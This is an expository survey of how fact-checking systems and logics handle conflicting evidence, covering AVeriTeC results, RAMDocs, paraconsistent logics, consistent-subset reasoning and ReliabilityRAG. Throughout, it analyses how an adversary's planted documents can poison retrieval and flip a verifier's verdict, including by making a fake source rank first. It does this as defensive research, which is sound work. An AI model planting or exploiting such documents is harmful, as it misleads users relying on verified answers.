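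Systems have scored very low on claims with conflicting evidence. In the 2024 shared task, a system got credit for a claim only if both its verdict and its evidence were good enough. The winner scored 0.63 overall and 0.19 on conflicting claims, and the average on those claims was 0.06. One team blocked its model from using the "conflicting" label because the model predicted it too often. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024) describes a separate classifier trained to find conflicting claims, which failed to learn from so few examples.

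Overall accuracy can be high despite this weakness. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists systems with up to 75.2 percent accuracy on the development set, but 61.0 percent of the claims in that set are refuted. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), only six of the 100 sampled AVeriTeC claims are conflicting, and a program that always answered "refuted" would score 66 percent on the sample.

A system can misclassify conflicting claims because it never retrieved the opposing evidence or because it misjudged the evidence it had. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) removed the first cause by giving models the annotators' evidence for 150 conflicting claims. The prompt strongly favoured the conflicting label. It listed four situations that call for that label, gave three worked examples and told the model not to collapse such cases into "refuted". Even so, the four models tested individually chose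 "supported" or "refuted" for between 21.3 percent (Mistral Small 4) and 48.0 percent (gpt-oss-120b) of the claims. GPT-5.6 Terra did so for 29.3 percent. With a neutral prompt that only named the four labels, the range was 59 to 64 percent.

Xu then asked the models in a fresh conversation whether the evidence was materially two-sided. Each of the two models whose answers met the study's validity conditions answered yes for about two thirds of the claims on which it had wrongly taken a side. So these models could often detect the conflict but did not base their verdict on it, like GPT-4o in Bao and colleagues' test. A verifier can therefore ask about conflict in a separate step and use ordinary code to act on the answer. This only partly solves the problem. When Xu had the models break down the evidence before giving a verdict, about half of the errors remained, and the strongest model improved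 mainly by labelling one-sided evidence as conflicting. The models might do better with more reasoning, which Xu switched off or kept to a minimum.

Two cautions apply to all of these results. Xu points out that nobody has reported how well annotators agreed on the conflicting class alone in AVeriTeC. Their agreement across all verdicts was 0.619, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The class is also tiny in the newest version of the task, with about seven of the 352 test claims (2 percent). *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that five of the six competing systems scored 0.00 on conflicting claims and the winner scored 0.29, which probably means it got two right.

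### RAMDocs: several right answers and a false one

A verifier may face both an ambiguous name and a planted document in the same search. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces the RAMDocs dataset to test this combination. One question is when Michael Jordan was born. The basketball player was born in 1963 and a professor of the same name in 1956, while an altered document gives 1998. A good answer matches 1963 and 1956 to the right people and leaves out 1998.

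The dataset has 500 such questions. Each has one to three correct answers, and one to three documents support each answer. Wang and colleagues also include at most two documents in which they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and at most two that are irrelevant or of poor quality. A response counts as correct only if it includes every correct answer and no wrong one.

Llama 3.3 70B scored 32.6 percent when it read all the documents together. It scored 34.4 percent, the best in the study, when a separate copy of the model defended each document over several rounds and another model summarised the debate. GPT-4o-mini scored 28.0 percent with the same method. These models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the pattern of errors is still informative. Wang and colleagues ran a controlled test with one honest document for each of two right answers,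 and raised the number of false documents from one to three. They reported that performance fell by 46 percent without debate and also declined with it. When they instead left out the false documents and gave one right answer more support than the other, the models without debate tended to drop the less common one. A system that treats the minority answer as an error will therefore suppress some planted falsehoods, but also correct answers that have less support.

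### Conflicts that no pair reveals

Testing sources two at a time can miss a contradiction even if every label is correct. Suppose the adversary drops Source 3 and plants a document saying that shops did not withdraw the batch (not-w). The evidence now includes r, r → w and not-w, and every pair among them is consistent:

- r and r → w are both true if the maker recalled the batch and shops withdrew it.
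- r and not-w are both true if the maker recalled the batch and shops ignored the recall.
- r → w and not-w are both true if there was no recall and no withdrawal.

The three cannot all be true, because r and r → w entail w, which contradicts the third. Even a perfect test that compared two sources at a time would report no contradiction, and a classical rule checker that relied on it would then prove the maker's bankruptcy. A contradiction graph, which draws a line between each pair of conflicting sources, would have no line here either.

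The looser definition of contradiction helps when the missing rule is general knowledge. A reader who knows that shops usually obey recalls will find r and not-w unlikely to be true together. A reader relying on general knowledge would miss the conflict if the rule appeared only in one document, such as a company's staff handbook.

Three-way conflicts also occur in practice. For example, Lin and colleagues found circular orderings in models' answers, in which any two answers are compatible but the full circle is contradictory. Testing every group of three would not be enough either, because a contradiction can depend on any number of statements. A fact, a chain of if-then rules and a denial of the last step contradict each other only when every statement is included, and the chain can be any length. Ten sources form 45 pairs but 1,013 groups of two or more, and twenty sources form more than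 a million such groups.

A verifier therefore has to check the evidence as a whole. One way is to translate all of it into logic and run a solver, which finds contradictions among any number of statements if the translation is right. Camarda and Ianni built a small system like this for witness statements. A language model turns two statements into facts and adds background knowledge, such as that nobody can stab a person with a gun, and a solver applies handwritten rules. But the rules only check for contradictions within one statement or between two, so the system would need more rules to find a three-way conflict. The other way is to give all the evidence to one language model, as every system in the AVerImaTeC task did. The model can then detect a joint conflict, but it isn't guaranteed to.

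### What each error does to the verdict

If a verifier misses the contradiction between Sources 1 and 3, the planted document stays in the evidence unchallenged. A fact-checker may then repeat Source 3 and reverse its verdict on r. A rule checker with no consistency test of its own can prove any statement from the contradictory evidence.

Finding a contradiction where there is none also does harm. Suppose the maker lifts the recall and publishes a notice saying so. A verifier that ignores dates will count two reports of a recall against one denial. If it repairs its evidence by majority, it will discard the correct notice and keep warning users about a recall that has ended. If it stops when it finds a contradiction, it will give no verdict.

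False alarms also add up, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of sources. If a detector wrongly flags 2 percent of consistent pairs and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among the 45 pairs from ten sources is about 60 percent. A verifier that stops at the first contradiction needs a far more accurate detector than a verifier that only marks the two sources for a closer look.

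## Paraconsistent logics

After a verifier finds the contradiction between Sources 1 and 3, it still has to determine what follows from all five sources together. It can keep every source and continue reasoning by using a paraconsistent logic, whereas stopping would lose the undisputed verdict on the batch's origin. The many paraconsistent logics differ in which classical rules they give up, and that choice affects what the verifier reports about r and w.

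### Belnap's computer

In *How a Computer Should Think*, first published in 1977, Belnap (2019) considered a machine that stores what several informants tell it and answers questions by inference from that information. Such information often becomes inconsistent because operators make mistakes or because the data come from several places (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Belnap wanted a small inconsistency not to affect the machine's answers on other subjects. His logic is called first degree entailment (FDE). The definitions below follow J. Michael Dunn's 1976 version.

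The machine keeps two kinds of mark. A statement gets a truth mark if some informant affirms it and a falsity mark if some informant denies it. Neither mark excludes the other, so a statement can have four values:

- true: it has only a truth mark.
- false: it has only a falsity mark.
- both: it has both marks (a glut).
- neither: it has no mark (a gap).

These values record testimony. A statement valued "true" may still be false in fact, if the only informant was wrong.

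The marks on a compound statement depend on the marks on its parts:

- "Not-A" has a truth mark if A has a falsity mark, and a falsity mark if A has a truth mark.
- "A and B" has a truth mark if A and B both have one, and a falsity mark if at least one of them has one.
- "A or B" has a truth mark if at least one of A and B has one, and a falsity mark if both have one.

"Not" therefore swaps true and false and leaves "both" and "neither" as they are. The other two rules give these tables:

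| A and B | B true | B both | B neither | B false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A true** | true | both | neither | false |
| **A both** | both | both | false | false |
| **A neither** | neither | false | neither | false |
| **A false** | false | false | false | false |

| A or B | B true | B both | B neither | B false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A true** | true | true | true | true |
| **A both** | true | both | true | both |
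| **A neither** | true | true | neither | neither |
| **A false** | true | both | neither | false |

The entry for "both or neither" is plain "true", which looks odd at first because one side is in dispute and the other is unknown. Suppose informants disagree about the recall (r) and nobody has mentioned bankruptcy (b). Then "r or b" has a truth mark because r has one, but it has no falsity mark because that would also require a denial of b.

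Premises entail a conclusion in FDE if the conclusion has a truth mark under every assignment of values that gives each premise a truth mark. The classical definition has the same form, but FDE has more assignments to check. The four letters of the recall example have 256 assignments in FDE, compared with 16 in classical logic.

The case of "r or b" also shows that the derivation of explosion fails in FDE at disjunctive syllogism, the step from "r or b" and not-r to b. When r is valued "both" and b is valued "neither", r, not-r and "r or b" all have truth marks, but b has none. The earlier step from r to "r or b" is still valid.

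A simple argument extends this result to any amount of evidence. If every letter that the sources mention has the value "both", then so does every statement built from those letters with "not", "and" and "or", so all the evidence is marked true. A letter that no source mentions can still have no mark. An adversary who plants documents about recalls, however many or contradictory, therefore cannot make an FDE verifier prove a bankruptcy that no source mentions.

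### The five sources in four values

The verifier reaches a verdict by checking whether the evidence entails the claim and whether it entails the claim's denial. The verdict is "supported" if only the claim follows, "refuted" if only the denial follows, "conflicting" if both follow, and "undecided" if neither does. These verdicts are nearly the same as AVeriTeC's four labels.

Sources 1 and 2 give r a truth mark and Source 3 gives it a falsity mark, so r is a glut. Source 5 gives p a truth mark. No source denies p, so the evidence entails p but not its denial, and the verdict is "supported". No evidence bears on b, so b is a gap. The verifier reaches a verdict on the batch's origin, which it would have lost by stopping, without having to decide who is right about the recall.

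Source 4 is the rule that shops withdraw a recalled batch. FDE has no "if" of its own, so the rule needs a translation, and the usual classical one is "not-r or w". Because not-r already has a truth mark, the whole statement has one too and places no constraint on w. The evidence therefore entails neither w nor its denial, and the verifier is undecided about whether shops withdrew the batch.

An ordinary solver can do all this reasoning if we replace each letter with two. Let r⁺ mean that some source affirms r, and r⁻ that some source denies it. The evidence then becomes r⁺, r⁻, "r⁻ or w⁺" and p⁺. These formulas contain no "not", so they cannot contradict one another, and the solver can test whether they entail w⁺ or b⁺. A company with a classical rule checker could keep its solver and change how it translates evidence into formulas.

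### What the verifier loses

The verifier would be undecided about w even if nobody had planted Source 3. The four honest sources give r a truth mark, but they do not rule out a falsity mark. Under the assignment that makes r "both" and w "neither", all four sources' claims have truth marks and w does not. So FDE does not let the verifier infer "shops withdrew it" from "the maker recalled the batch" and "if the maker recalled the batch, shops withdrew it", even when no sources disagree. TPTP's *Belnap's First Degree Entailment (FDE) Logic*, an entry in a library for theorem-proving programs, calls the logic "not very useful" because it has no conditional.

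The philosopher Graham Priest's Logic of Paradox, or LP, has the same weakness. LP uses the tables above without the value "neither", so every statement is true, false or both. It therefore entails "b or not-b" for any b, which FDE does not. The verdicts in the recall example stay the same, because b's value still varies between LP assignments and the verifier remains undecided. Golan points out in *A simple sequent system for minimally inconsistent LP* that the same statements are always true in LP and classical logic, but different inferences are valid. For example, if r is both and w is false, then r and "not-r or w" are each at least true while w is not, so w does not follow from them in LP.

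*Minimally inconsistent LP* (Priest, 1991) proposes to remedy this by treating consistency as the default. The verifier takes all the LP assignments that fit the evidence and discards any that makes all the same letters "both" as another assignment, plus at least one more. A conclusion follows if it is at least true in every remaining assignment. Golan quotes Priest's reason for the rule, that a situation is "no more inconsistent than we are forced to assume".

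Without Source 3, thirty of the 81 LP assignments fit the evidence. The rule keeps only the two that contain no gluts, which are the classical models of that evidence. The maker is bankrupt in one and solvent in the other. The verifier therefore recovers every classical conclusion, including w.

With Source 3, eighteen assignments fit, and all of them make r "both". The rule keeps the four in which r is the only glut. In all four, p is plain "true", so the verifier can reason from p as usual. Suppose a sixth source reports that the Ohio factory keeps samples of every batch it makes. In ordinary LP, it does not follow that the factory has samples of this batch, because p might be a glut. In minimally inconsistent LP, it does follow, although the sources still disagree about the recall. The inference from r to w still fails, because w is false in two of the four assignments.

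So the planted denial of the recall removes w, which the verifier would otherwise have concluded. A logic is nonmonotonic if new premises can cancel old conclusions. *On Priest on nonmonotonic and inductive logic* observes that the logic still preserves truth, provided that no contradiction holds. If all the premises are true, some consistent assignment matches the facts, and the rule never discards a consistent assignment. This guarantee does not help with the recall, because either Source 1 or Source 3 must be wrong.

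Priest also proved that premises entail everything in minimally inconsistent LP only if they already do in LP, so the stronger logic's extra conclusions do not bring explosion back. Beall (2012), in *Why Priest's reassurance is not reassuring*, objects that minimally inconsistent LP is either unsuitable as a universal logic or has no clear role. He is challenging Priest's ambition to make the logic a standard for all reasoning, whereas the designer of a verifier needs only a workable rule for one collection of evidence. For that purpose, the practical drawback is the extra computation needed to compare assignments with one another.

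Adaptive logics, which Diderik Batens pioneered in Belgium, turn a similar default into a procedure. The reasoner uses disjunctive syllogism freely but records which statement must be consistent for each use to hold. A verifier that reads Sources 1 and 4 first would infer w on the condition that r is consistent, then withdraw w on reaching Source 3. A verifier can also have to withdraw a conclusion without new evidence, if a long chain of inferences from the original premises produces a contradiction.

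### Marking statements as consistent

The Brazilian logician Newton da Costa began a different tradition in his doctoral work of 1963. In the logics that grew out of it, the user states that a claim r is consistent by writing ∘r. In these logics, r and not-r do not entail everything, but r, not-r and ∘r together do. With enough of these consistency statements, the user can recover every classical inference. For example, r, "not-r or w" and ∘r entail w.

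The marks can also bring explosion back. If the verifier's owner marks r as consistent while all the sources agree, and an adversary then plants Source 3, the evidence contains r, not-r and ∘r, which together entail that the maker is bankrupt. The owner has to remove the mark as soon as a conflict appears, whereas minimally inconsistent LP withdraws the assumption of consistency automatically.

Da Costa's own systems carry a further risk. In the first, C₁, ∘r is shorthand for an ordinary formula, "not both r and not-r". Any document might contain the corresponding sentence, such as "the maker cannot both have recalled the batch and not have recalled it". In C₁, that sentence together with Sources 1 and 3 entails every statement, even though most readers would consider it a truism and it adds nothing in LP, where it is true under every assignment. A verifier built on C₁ would need to stop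 its sources from supplying such sentences.

### Other readings of "if"

C₁ has a separate "if" that obeys modus ponens, the rule that w follows from r and "if r then w". If the verifier translates Source 4 with this "if", w follows from Sources 1 and 4 even though Source 3 denies r. The table compares the results.

| Claim | FDE or LP, without Source 3 | Minimally inconsistent LP, without Source 3 | FDE or either version of LP, all five sources | C₁ with its own "if", all five sources |
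|---|---|---|---|---|
| r: the maker recalled the batch | supported | supported | conflict | conflict |
| w: shops withdrew it | undecided | supported | undecided | supported |
| p: the batch comes from Ohio | supported | supported | supported | supported |
| b: the maker is bankrupt | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |

In the last column, the verifier reports a conflict about r but supports w outright, even though w depends on r. The undecided verdict in the other logics is better, but b gets the same verdict. A user would want to know that two sources and a rule point towards a withdrawal and that the recall is in dispute. The four values do not record which premises could have led to w, so the verifier has to keep track of them to report this.

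The Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski met the same difficulty in 1948, in the first formally developed paraconsistent logic. He modelled a discussion whose participants may each be consistent but contradict one another. A statement holds in the discussion if at least one participant asserts it. Both r and not-r can then hold, but "r and not-r" cannot, because no single participant asserts it. This prevents explosion, but it also prevents the verifier from combining what different sources report. If one source reports the recall and another gives the rule about shops, w does not follow with the ordinary "if". Jaśkowski therefore introduced a new conditional, which means roughly "if some participant states r, then w". The verifier can then infer w, but it can do so whoever asserts r, including an adversary.

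The choice of "if" matters even more for three-way conflicts, such as the one that arises if the adversary plants not-w in place of Source 3. If the rule means "not-r or w", FDE and both versions of LP entail r and not-w, but neither not-r nor w. The verifier would report, with no sign of conflict on either claim, that the maker recalled the batch and that shops did not withdraw it. One planted document would have reversed the verdict on w that minimally inconsistent LP gives without it. The evidence does entail that either r or w is both true and false, but a verifier that checks one claim at a time will miss this. With the "if" of C₁, the evidence entails both w and not-w, so the verifier reports a conflict on w, the claim the user is checking. A verifier that uses the simpler "not-r or w" should also run a classical consistency test and attach a warning if the test fails.

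### Whether "both" is an answer

When sources disagree about whether the maker recalled the batch, a verifier with no information about their reliability has no grounds for saying more than "both." Someone deciding whether to take the drug may object that this only repeats the problem. But a verdict for one side would be a guess, and the user could not distinguish it from a verdict backed by good evidence. "Both" is also more informative than "undecided" alone, because the user learns that there are conflicting sources to examine rather than a lack of sources.

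The reply works for a verifier that has no information about its sources. Most verifiers have some, such as who published a document, when, and how many others agree with it. Belnap's values record only whether someone affirmed r and whether someone denied it, not how many sources did so or how reliable they are. A hundred independent reports of the recall and one anonymous denial therefore produce the same value, "both", as one report and a hundred denials. In the first case, "both" is hard to defend as the final verdict, but it is still useful as an input to a method that weighs sources.

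Belnap's informants only affirm or deny a sentence, but a verifier that passes its results to another verifier may report "both". Suppose one verifier reports that r is true only, and a second reports that it is both true and false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values* uses a similar case to show that four values are no longer enough for the receiving computer. It may receive any combination of the four, so it needs sixteen. Verifiers can avoid needing the extra values by exchanging the underlying documents and letting each recipient work out its own values.

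Someone can use a paraconsistent logic without believing that the maker both recalled the batch and did not. Priest holds that some contradictions are true, a view called dialetheism. His best-known candidate is the sentence "This sentence is not true", which seems to be true if it is not true and not true if it is. But paraconsistency is a property of rules of inference, so someone who thinks every contradiction is false can still want a paraconsistent logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, in which an electron orbits the nucleus without radiating energy. The theory also included Maxwell's equations, which require an orbiting electron to radiate. Physicists could see the inconsistency and did not draw arbitrary conclusions about electrons from it. A verifier can treat its evidence the same way, reading "both" as a statement about what the sources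 report.

### Asking a language model twice

Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, built a modern version of Belnap's computer with a language model as the informant. The paper extends a 2025 conference version. For each simple statement, such as "Valium is a sedative", the system uses one prompt to check whether the model can verify the statement and a separate prompt to check whether it can refute it. It repeats each prompt three times and takes the majority answer.

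The two answers together determine the statement's truth value. The value is true for "verified" and "cannot refute", and false for "cannot verify" and "refuted". The statement is a glut if the model both verifies and refutes it, and a gap if the model can do neither. The paper's example of a gap is the claim that America was discovered in 1492. The model could not verify this claim because people had reached the continent earlier, and could not refute it because it is correct as a claim about European exploration. Another value covers failures such as timeouts, but none occurred in the experiments.

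The values go to a tableau reasoner, a program that breaks statements into their parts and looks for a way to make them all hold. It uses Richard Angell's logic of analytic containment, which is related to FDE but stricter. Disjunctive syllogism and addition both fail in this logic. Addition, the step from r to "r or b", fails because b may bring in a subject that the premise does not contain. Abelard's account of what follows from what imposed a similar requirement.

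Allen and colleagues prove that the reasoner remains sound and complete when a language model supplies the values. Sound means that every conclusion it derives follows in the logic, and complete means that it can derive every conclusion that follows. The proof depends on storing the model's first result for each statement and always reusing it. The stored results then form a fixed table of values, and the logic already covers every such table. The theorems therefore concern how the reasoner handles the values, as the paper stresses, and would hold even if the model answered at random.

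Allen and colleagues tested how good the values are in May 2025, using six models on 400 question-and-answer pairs from GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, and 400 from SimpleQA, which has short factual ones. Half of the answers were wrong. For comparison, the same models judged each answer true or false in a single step. They calculated macro-F1, which averages a measure of accuracy over the true and false classes, only on the pairs for which the model gave a definite verdict.

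| Test | Models | Macro-F1, single question | Macro-F1, two questions | Pairs with a definite verdict, two questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | large | 0.633 | 0.699 | 58.9% |
| GPQA | small | 0.559 | 0.608 | 50.4% |
| SimpleQA | large | 0.657 | 0.736 | 58.4% |
| SimpleQA | small | 0.570 | 0.624 | 49.9% |

The average gain was about 6 points, and the models left nearly half of the pairs without a verdict. On a balanced test, macro-F1 is close to accuracy, so in the first row the single question got roughly 63 of every 100 pairs right and 37 wrong, while the two questions got 41 right, got 18 wrong and abstained on 41. The two-question result is better if a wrong verdict does much more harm than a missing one. But the single-question baseline had to judge every pair, and Allen and colleagues did not test whether it would have done as well if it could also skip the pairs it was least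 certain about. GPT-4o Mini scored lower on GPQA with two questions than with one under all three styles of prompt. The two-question method also used about twice as many tokens and took nearly three times as long.

Gluts made up about 30 percent of all pairs and were more common than gaps. Allen and colleagues regard them as real inconsistencies in what a model knows, but their detailed results suggest that the prompt accounts for many of them. With short prompts, GPT-4o both verified and refuted 5.8 percent of the SimpleQA answers. With longer prompts that told it to work through the evidence for or against each answer, it did so for 56.0 percent of the same answers. A model told to build a case against a statement can often find one. The rate under the longer prompts also differed between model families, averaging 59.0 percent for the GPT models and 19.6 percent for Claude. Before treating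 gluts as a sign of disputed evidence, developers of a verifier should measure how many gluts its prompts produce for undisputed facts.

Another recent system, described in *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), trains a model to look for both a proof of a claim and a proof of its denial, and uses Lean to check them. The possible answers are true, false and unknown. If the premises were contradictory, Lean would accept both proofs, and none of the three answers describes that result.

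### A medication knowledge base

Allen and colleagues also tried their reasoner on 228 statements about drugs: 28 general rules and 200 facts about particular drugs. Some of the rules were deliberately wrong, including one stating that all benzodiazepines, the class of sedatives that includes Valium, are non-addictive. The program applied the rules to the facts and derived 712 further statements, among them that Valium is non-addictive. It then prompted GPT-4o to verify and refute each derived statement. If the model refuted a statement, the program kept the statement and recorded the refutation beside it.

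This produced 92 gluts and two gaps. The largest group of gluts covered all 25 opioids in the collection, which a rule classified as non-addictive. Others concerned beta-blockers classified by a rule as safe for people with asthma, and antibiotics classified as safe for children. In the paper's examples, statements that followed from correct rules, such as that ibuprofen relieves pain, agreed with the model. The full run took less than 13 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model.

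A glut here means that the model disagreed with the knowledge base, rather than with itself as in the question-and-answer tests. The system is therefore useful for finding bad rules, at least when the errors contradict well-known medical facts. Allen and colleagues count the conflicts they found but do not report how often the model let false conclusions through, so it is unclear how many errors the system would miss.

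Allen and colleagues also report that the knowledge base remained satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of values made all its statements hold despite the 92 gluts. The logic guaranteed this, since giving the value "both" to every simple statement satisfies any such collection of facts and rules. The run therefore shows that the program works as designed, but not that paraconsistent reasoning beats the alternatives. A simpler program could have derived the same 712 statements, asked the model about each one and printed a list of disagreements. Allen and colleagues leave to future work a comparison with classical reasoners, including how often those would explode or need repair on the same data.

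In both experiments, the model answered from what it had learned in training, so planted documents played no part. That works for Valium, which the medical literature discusses at length. Allen and colleagues expect the model to return a gap for a statement about an unknown compound, and the same would probably happen with the recall of a single batch. They suggest adding retrieved documents to the prompts, with separate searches for verification and refutation. Their theorems would still apply, because the proofs require only that the stored values stay fixed. But those values would then depend on what the searches found, and a single planted denial could turn a verified recall into a glut if the model believed it.

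## Reasoning from consistent subsets of the evidence

A verifier can keep classical logic by applying it only to consistent subsets of the evidence. Rescher and Manor (1970) developed this method in *On inference from inconsistent premisses* and discussed conflicting reports as one of its uses. Paraconsistent logics instead keep all the evidence and give up some classical inferences.

### Maximal consistent subsets

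A consistent subset of the evidence is maximal if adding any other item would create a contradiction. The recall example has exactly two maximal consistent subsets:

- Subset A contains Sources 1, 2, 4 and 5. It entails that the maker recalled the batch (r), that shops withdrew it (w) and that it comes from Ohio (p).
- Subset B contains Sources 3, 4 and 5. It entails that the maker did not recall the batch and that it comes from Ohio, but neither w nor not-w.

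A and B are the only maximal consistent subsets, because Source 3 contradicts both Source 1 and Source 2, while Sources 4 and 5 are consistent with either side. Explosion cannot occur within a consistent subset, so neither A nor B entails that the maker is bankrupt (b).

The result depends on what the verifier counts as one item and whether it counts repeated claims. If Sources 3 and 5 were a single document that denied the recall and also gave Ohio as the origin, Subset A would exclude that document and lose the only evidence for p. Splitting documents into separate claims avoids this. Logicians usually work with sets of statements, which contain r only once however many sources assert it, so A and B would have three statements each. To count Source 2 separately, the verifier has to keep a list of sources instead.

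### Which subsets to trust

Rescher and Manor call a claim an inevitable consequence if it follows from every maximal consistent subset of the evidence, and a weak consequence if it follows from at least one. They consider it too permissive to accept all weak consequences, because these may contradict one another, and too restrictive to accept only inevitable ones. As a compromise, they prefer some subsets over others and accept what follows from all the preferred ones. The preferred subsets might be the largest, or those that keep the most trusted sources.

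The table gives the results for the recall example. As before, the verifier tests both the claim and its denial, and reports a conflict if it accepts both.

| Claim | Every subset | Some subset | Largest subset | Ranking, Source 1 first | Ranking, Source 3 first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r: the maker recalled the batch | undecided | conflict | supported | supported | refuted |
| w: shops withdrew it | undecided | supported | supported | supported | undecided |
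| p: the batch comes from Ohio | supported | supported | supported | supported | supported |
| b: the maker is bankrupt | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |

All five columns keep p. The every-subset rule is cautious acceptance, so a single false document can block r, however many honest documents report the recall. But the rule handles three-way conflicts better than the simplest paraconsistent logics. If the adversary plants not-w instead of not-r, it follows in those logics that shops kept the batch on sale, whereas the every-subset rule leaves both r and w undecided.

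The some-subset rule has the same fault as da Costa's C₁, because it supports w outright even though w depends on r, which is in dispute. *A Strengthening of the Rescher–Manor Consequence Relations* (Batens 2003) compares five rules of this family, including a stricter one called the argued rule, which accepts a claim if some subset entails it and no subset entails its denial. The argued rule leaves r undecided but still supports w, because no source denies the withdrawal. According to Batens, it avoids explicit contradictions such as r and not-r, while the every-subset and largest-subset rules guarantee that all their conclusions are jointly consistent.

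The largest-subset rule selects A because it has four sources and B has three. Sources 4 and 5 belong to both, so the choice depends only on the remaining sources, two in A and one in B. An adversary who plants two more denials would make the rule select B.

In 1989, Gerhard Brewka proposed a ranking rule called preferred subtheories. If every source has its own rank, the verifier goes down the ranking and keeps each source that is consistent with those it has already kept. This takes only one consistency test per source and produces a single subset. Roos (2024) observes in *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge* that a logic he developed around the same time also draws its conclusions from preferred maximal consistent subsets.

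If several sources share a rank, Brewka's rule can leave more than one subset. Suppose the verifier ranks Source 4 first and the other four sources equal second. The rule keeps both A and B, so r is undecided. Benferhat, Cayrol and colleagues refine the rule in *Inconsistency management and prioritized syntax-based entailment* by comparing how many sources each subset keeps at each rank. A keeps three of the four second-ranked sources and B keeps two, so the verifier selects A and supports r.

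A ranking can protect the verdict from any number of low-ranked planted documents. But if the adversary can make Source 3 look like the maker's own website, and the verifier ranks that site first, that one document is enough to flip r.

### Database repairs

Marcelo Arenas, Leopoldo Bertossi and Jan Chomicki applied a version of the every-subset rule to databases in their 1999 paper *Consistent Query Answers in Inconsistent Databases*. A database has constraints, such as a rule that each batch has only one recall status. A repair is a database that meets all the constraints and differs from the original as little as possible. An answer to a query is consistent if it holds in every repair.

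Suppose one table lists the batch's recall status and another lists its origin as Ohio. Sources 1 and 2 both give the row "recalled", and Source 3 gives the row "not recalled". Each of the two repairs keeps one of these rows and the origin row. A query for the origin therefore returns Ohio, while a query for the recall status returns nothing. When constraints only forbid certain combinations of rows, as here, the repairs are the maximal consistent subsets of the rows. Repairs never remove constraints, which suits a verifier whose rules are more reliable than its facts.

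The main difficulty is the number of repairs. If twenty batches each have two conflicting statuses, there are 2²⁰ repairs, or about a million. For a limited class of queries, Arenas and colleagues avoid listing the repairs by rewriting the query. The rewritten query returns a status only if no other row for the same batch contradicts it, and an ordinary database engine can run it. But for some simple queries that join two tables, deciding whether an answer holds in every repair is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large databases. The every-subset rule is even harder in full propositional logic.

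A stricter rule uses only the rows that belong to every repair. With a fixed list of forbidden combinations, the program can find these rows quickly by deleting every row that takes part in a minimal conflict. It then runs the query once on the remaining rows. This loses some answers. Suppose one row dates the recall to 3 March and another to 9 June, although a batch can have only one recall date. Both repairs contain a recall, so under the every-repair rule the program concludes that there was one. Under the stricter rule, it deletes both rows and gives no answer. The stricter rule is justified if both rows could be false, for instance because they come from the same careless or dishonest source.

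### ReliabilityRAG

The largest-subset rule has a recent application in web search. ReliabilityRAG, a system by Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, filters search results before a language model uses them to answer a question:

1. The language model answers the question from each document on its own.
2. An NLI model compares every pair of answers. If it puts the probability of a contradiction at 0.5 or more, the program links the two documents.
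3. The program finds the largest set of documents with no link between any two of them. If several sets tie, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked search results.
4. The language model answers the question again, using only the documents in that set.

When asked whether the maker recalled the batch, the model answers "yes" based on Sources 1 and 2, "no" based on Source 3, and "I don't know" based on Sources 4 and 5. The contradiction graph links Source 3 to Sources 1 and 2. The largest set of sources with no links between them is Subset A, which contains Sources 1, 2, 4 and 5.

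If the links correctly mark which pairs of documents contradict each other, and every contradiction in the evidence comes down to such a pair, then a set of documents is consistent exactly when it contains no linked pair. The largest set without a linked pair is therefore the largest consistent subset. This fails when three documents contradict each other only when taken together, because no two of them are linked and the selected set can contain all three.

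ReliabilityRAG also differs from the logical rule in how it treats ties. The logical rule accepts only what follows from all the largest consistent subsets, so one report of the recall against one denial would leave r undecided. ReliabilityRAG picks the side with the top-ranked document, so a planted document that ranks first would decide the verdict. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours the top-ranked view when a question has several valid answers, and they suggest detecting such cases and presenting each view.

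The links depend on the question as well as the documents. This helps when an honest document contains an error about something else, because the error doesn't count against it. But it causes problems when a conclusion needs two documents. If asked whether shops withdrew the batch, a model that reads one document at a time would answer "I don't know" for all five, since none settles the question alone. There would then be no links, and the planted denial would not be removed. In their experiments, Shen and colleagues remove documents that produce "I don't know" before building the graph, which would leave no documents in this example.

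Finding the largest consistent set of documents is NP-hard, and in the worst case the time grows exponentially with the number of documents. But for 20 documents, an ordinary processor can check every subset in milliseconds. With ten documents and the model Mistral-7B, the whole procedure took a median of 0.61 seconds, compared with 0.17 seconds for ordinary RAG. Answering from each document separately took most of the extra time.

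For larger collections, the program draws 20 small samples, favouring higher-ranked documents. It gets an answer from each sample and applies the same graph method to the samples.

### What the theorem assumes

If the NLI model never makes a mistake, the largest consistent set of documents is exactly the set of honest ones, provided that fewer than half of the documents are planted, the honest ones agree, and every planted one contradicts every honest one. A consistent set that contains a planted document cannot contain an honest one, so it is smaller than the set of all honest documents.

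Shen and colleagues also prove a theorem for an imperfect NLI model. Let k′ be the number of planted documents and m = k − k′ the number of honest ones. The theorem assumes that:

- At most a fifth of the documents are planted.
- The chance of a false link between two honest documents is at most ε₁, where ε₁ < μ/m.
- The chance of a missing link between an honest and a planted document is at most ε₂, where ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1)/((1 + δ)em).
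- Errors on different pairs are independent.
- The number of documents is large enough.

Here μ is a constant between 0 and ½, δ is a constant between 0 and 1, and e is about 2.718. The theorem makes no assumption about links between planted documents, and the proof takes the worst case, in which there are none. The theorem implies that the chance of a planted document getting into the largest set shrinks exponentially as k grows. This is because, with so few false links, at least (1 − μ)m honest documents almost certainly remain unlinked to one another, and a planted document can join a set that large only if the NLI model misses its contradiction with nearly every honest document in the set.

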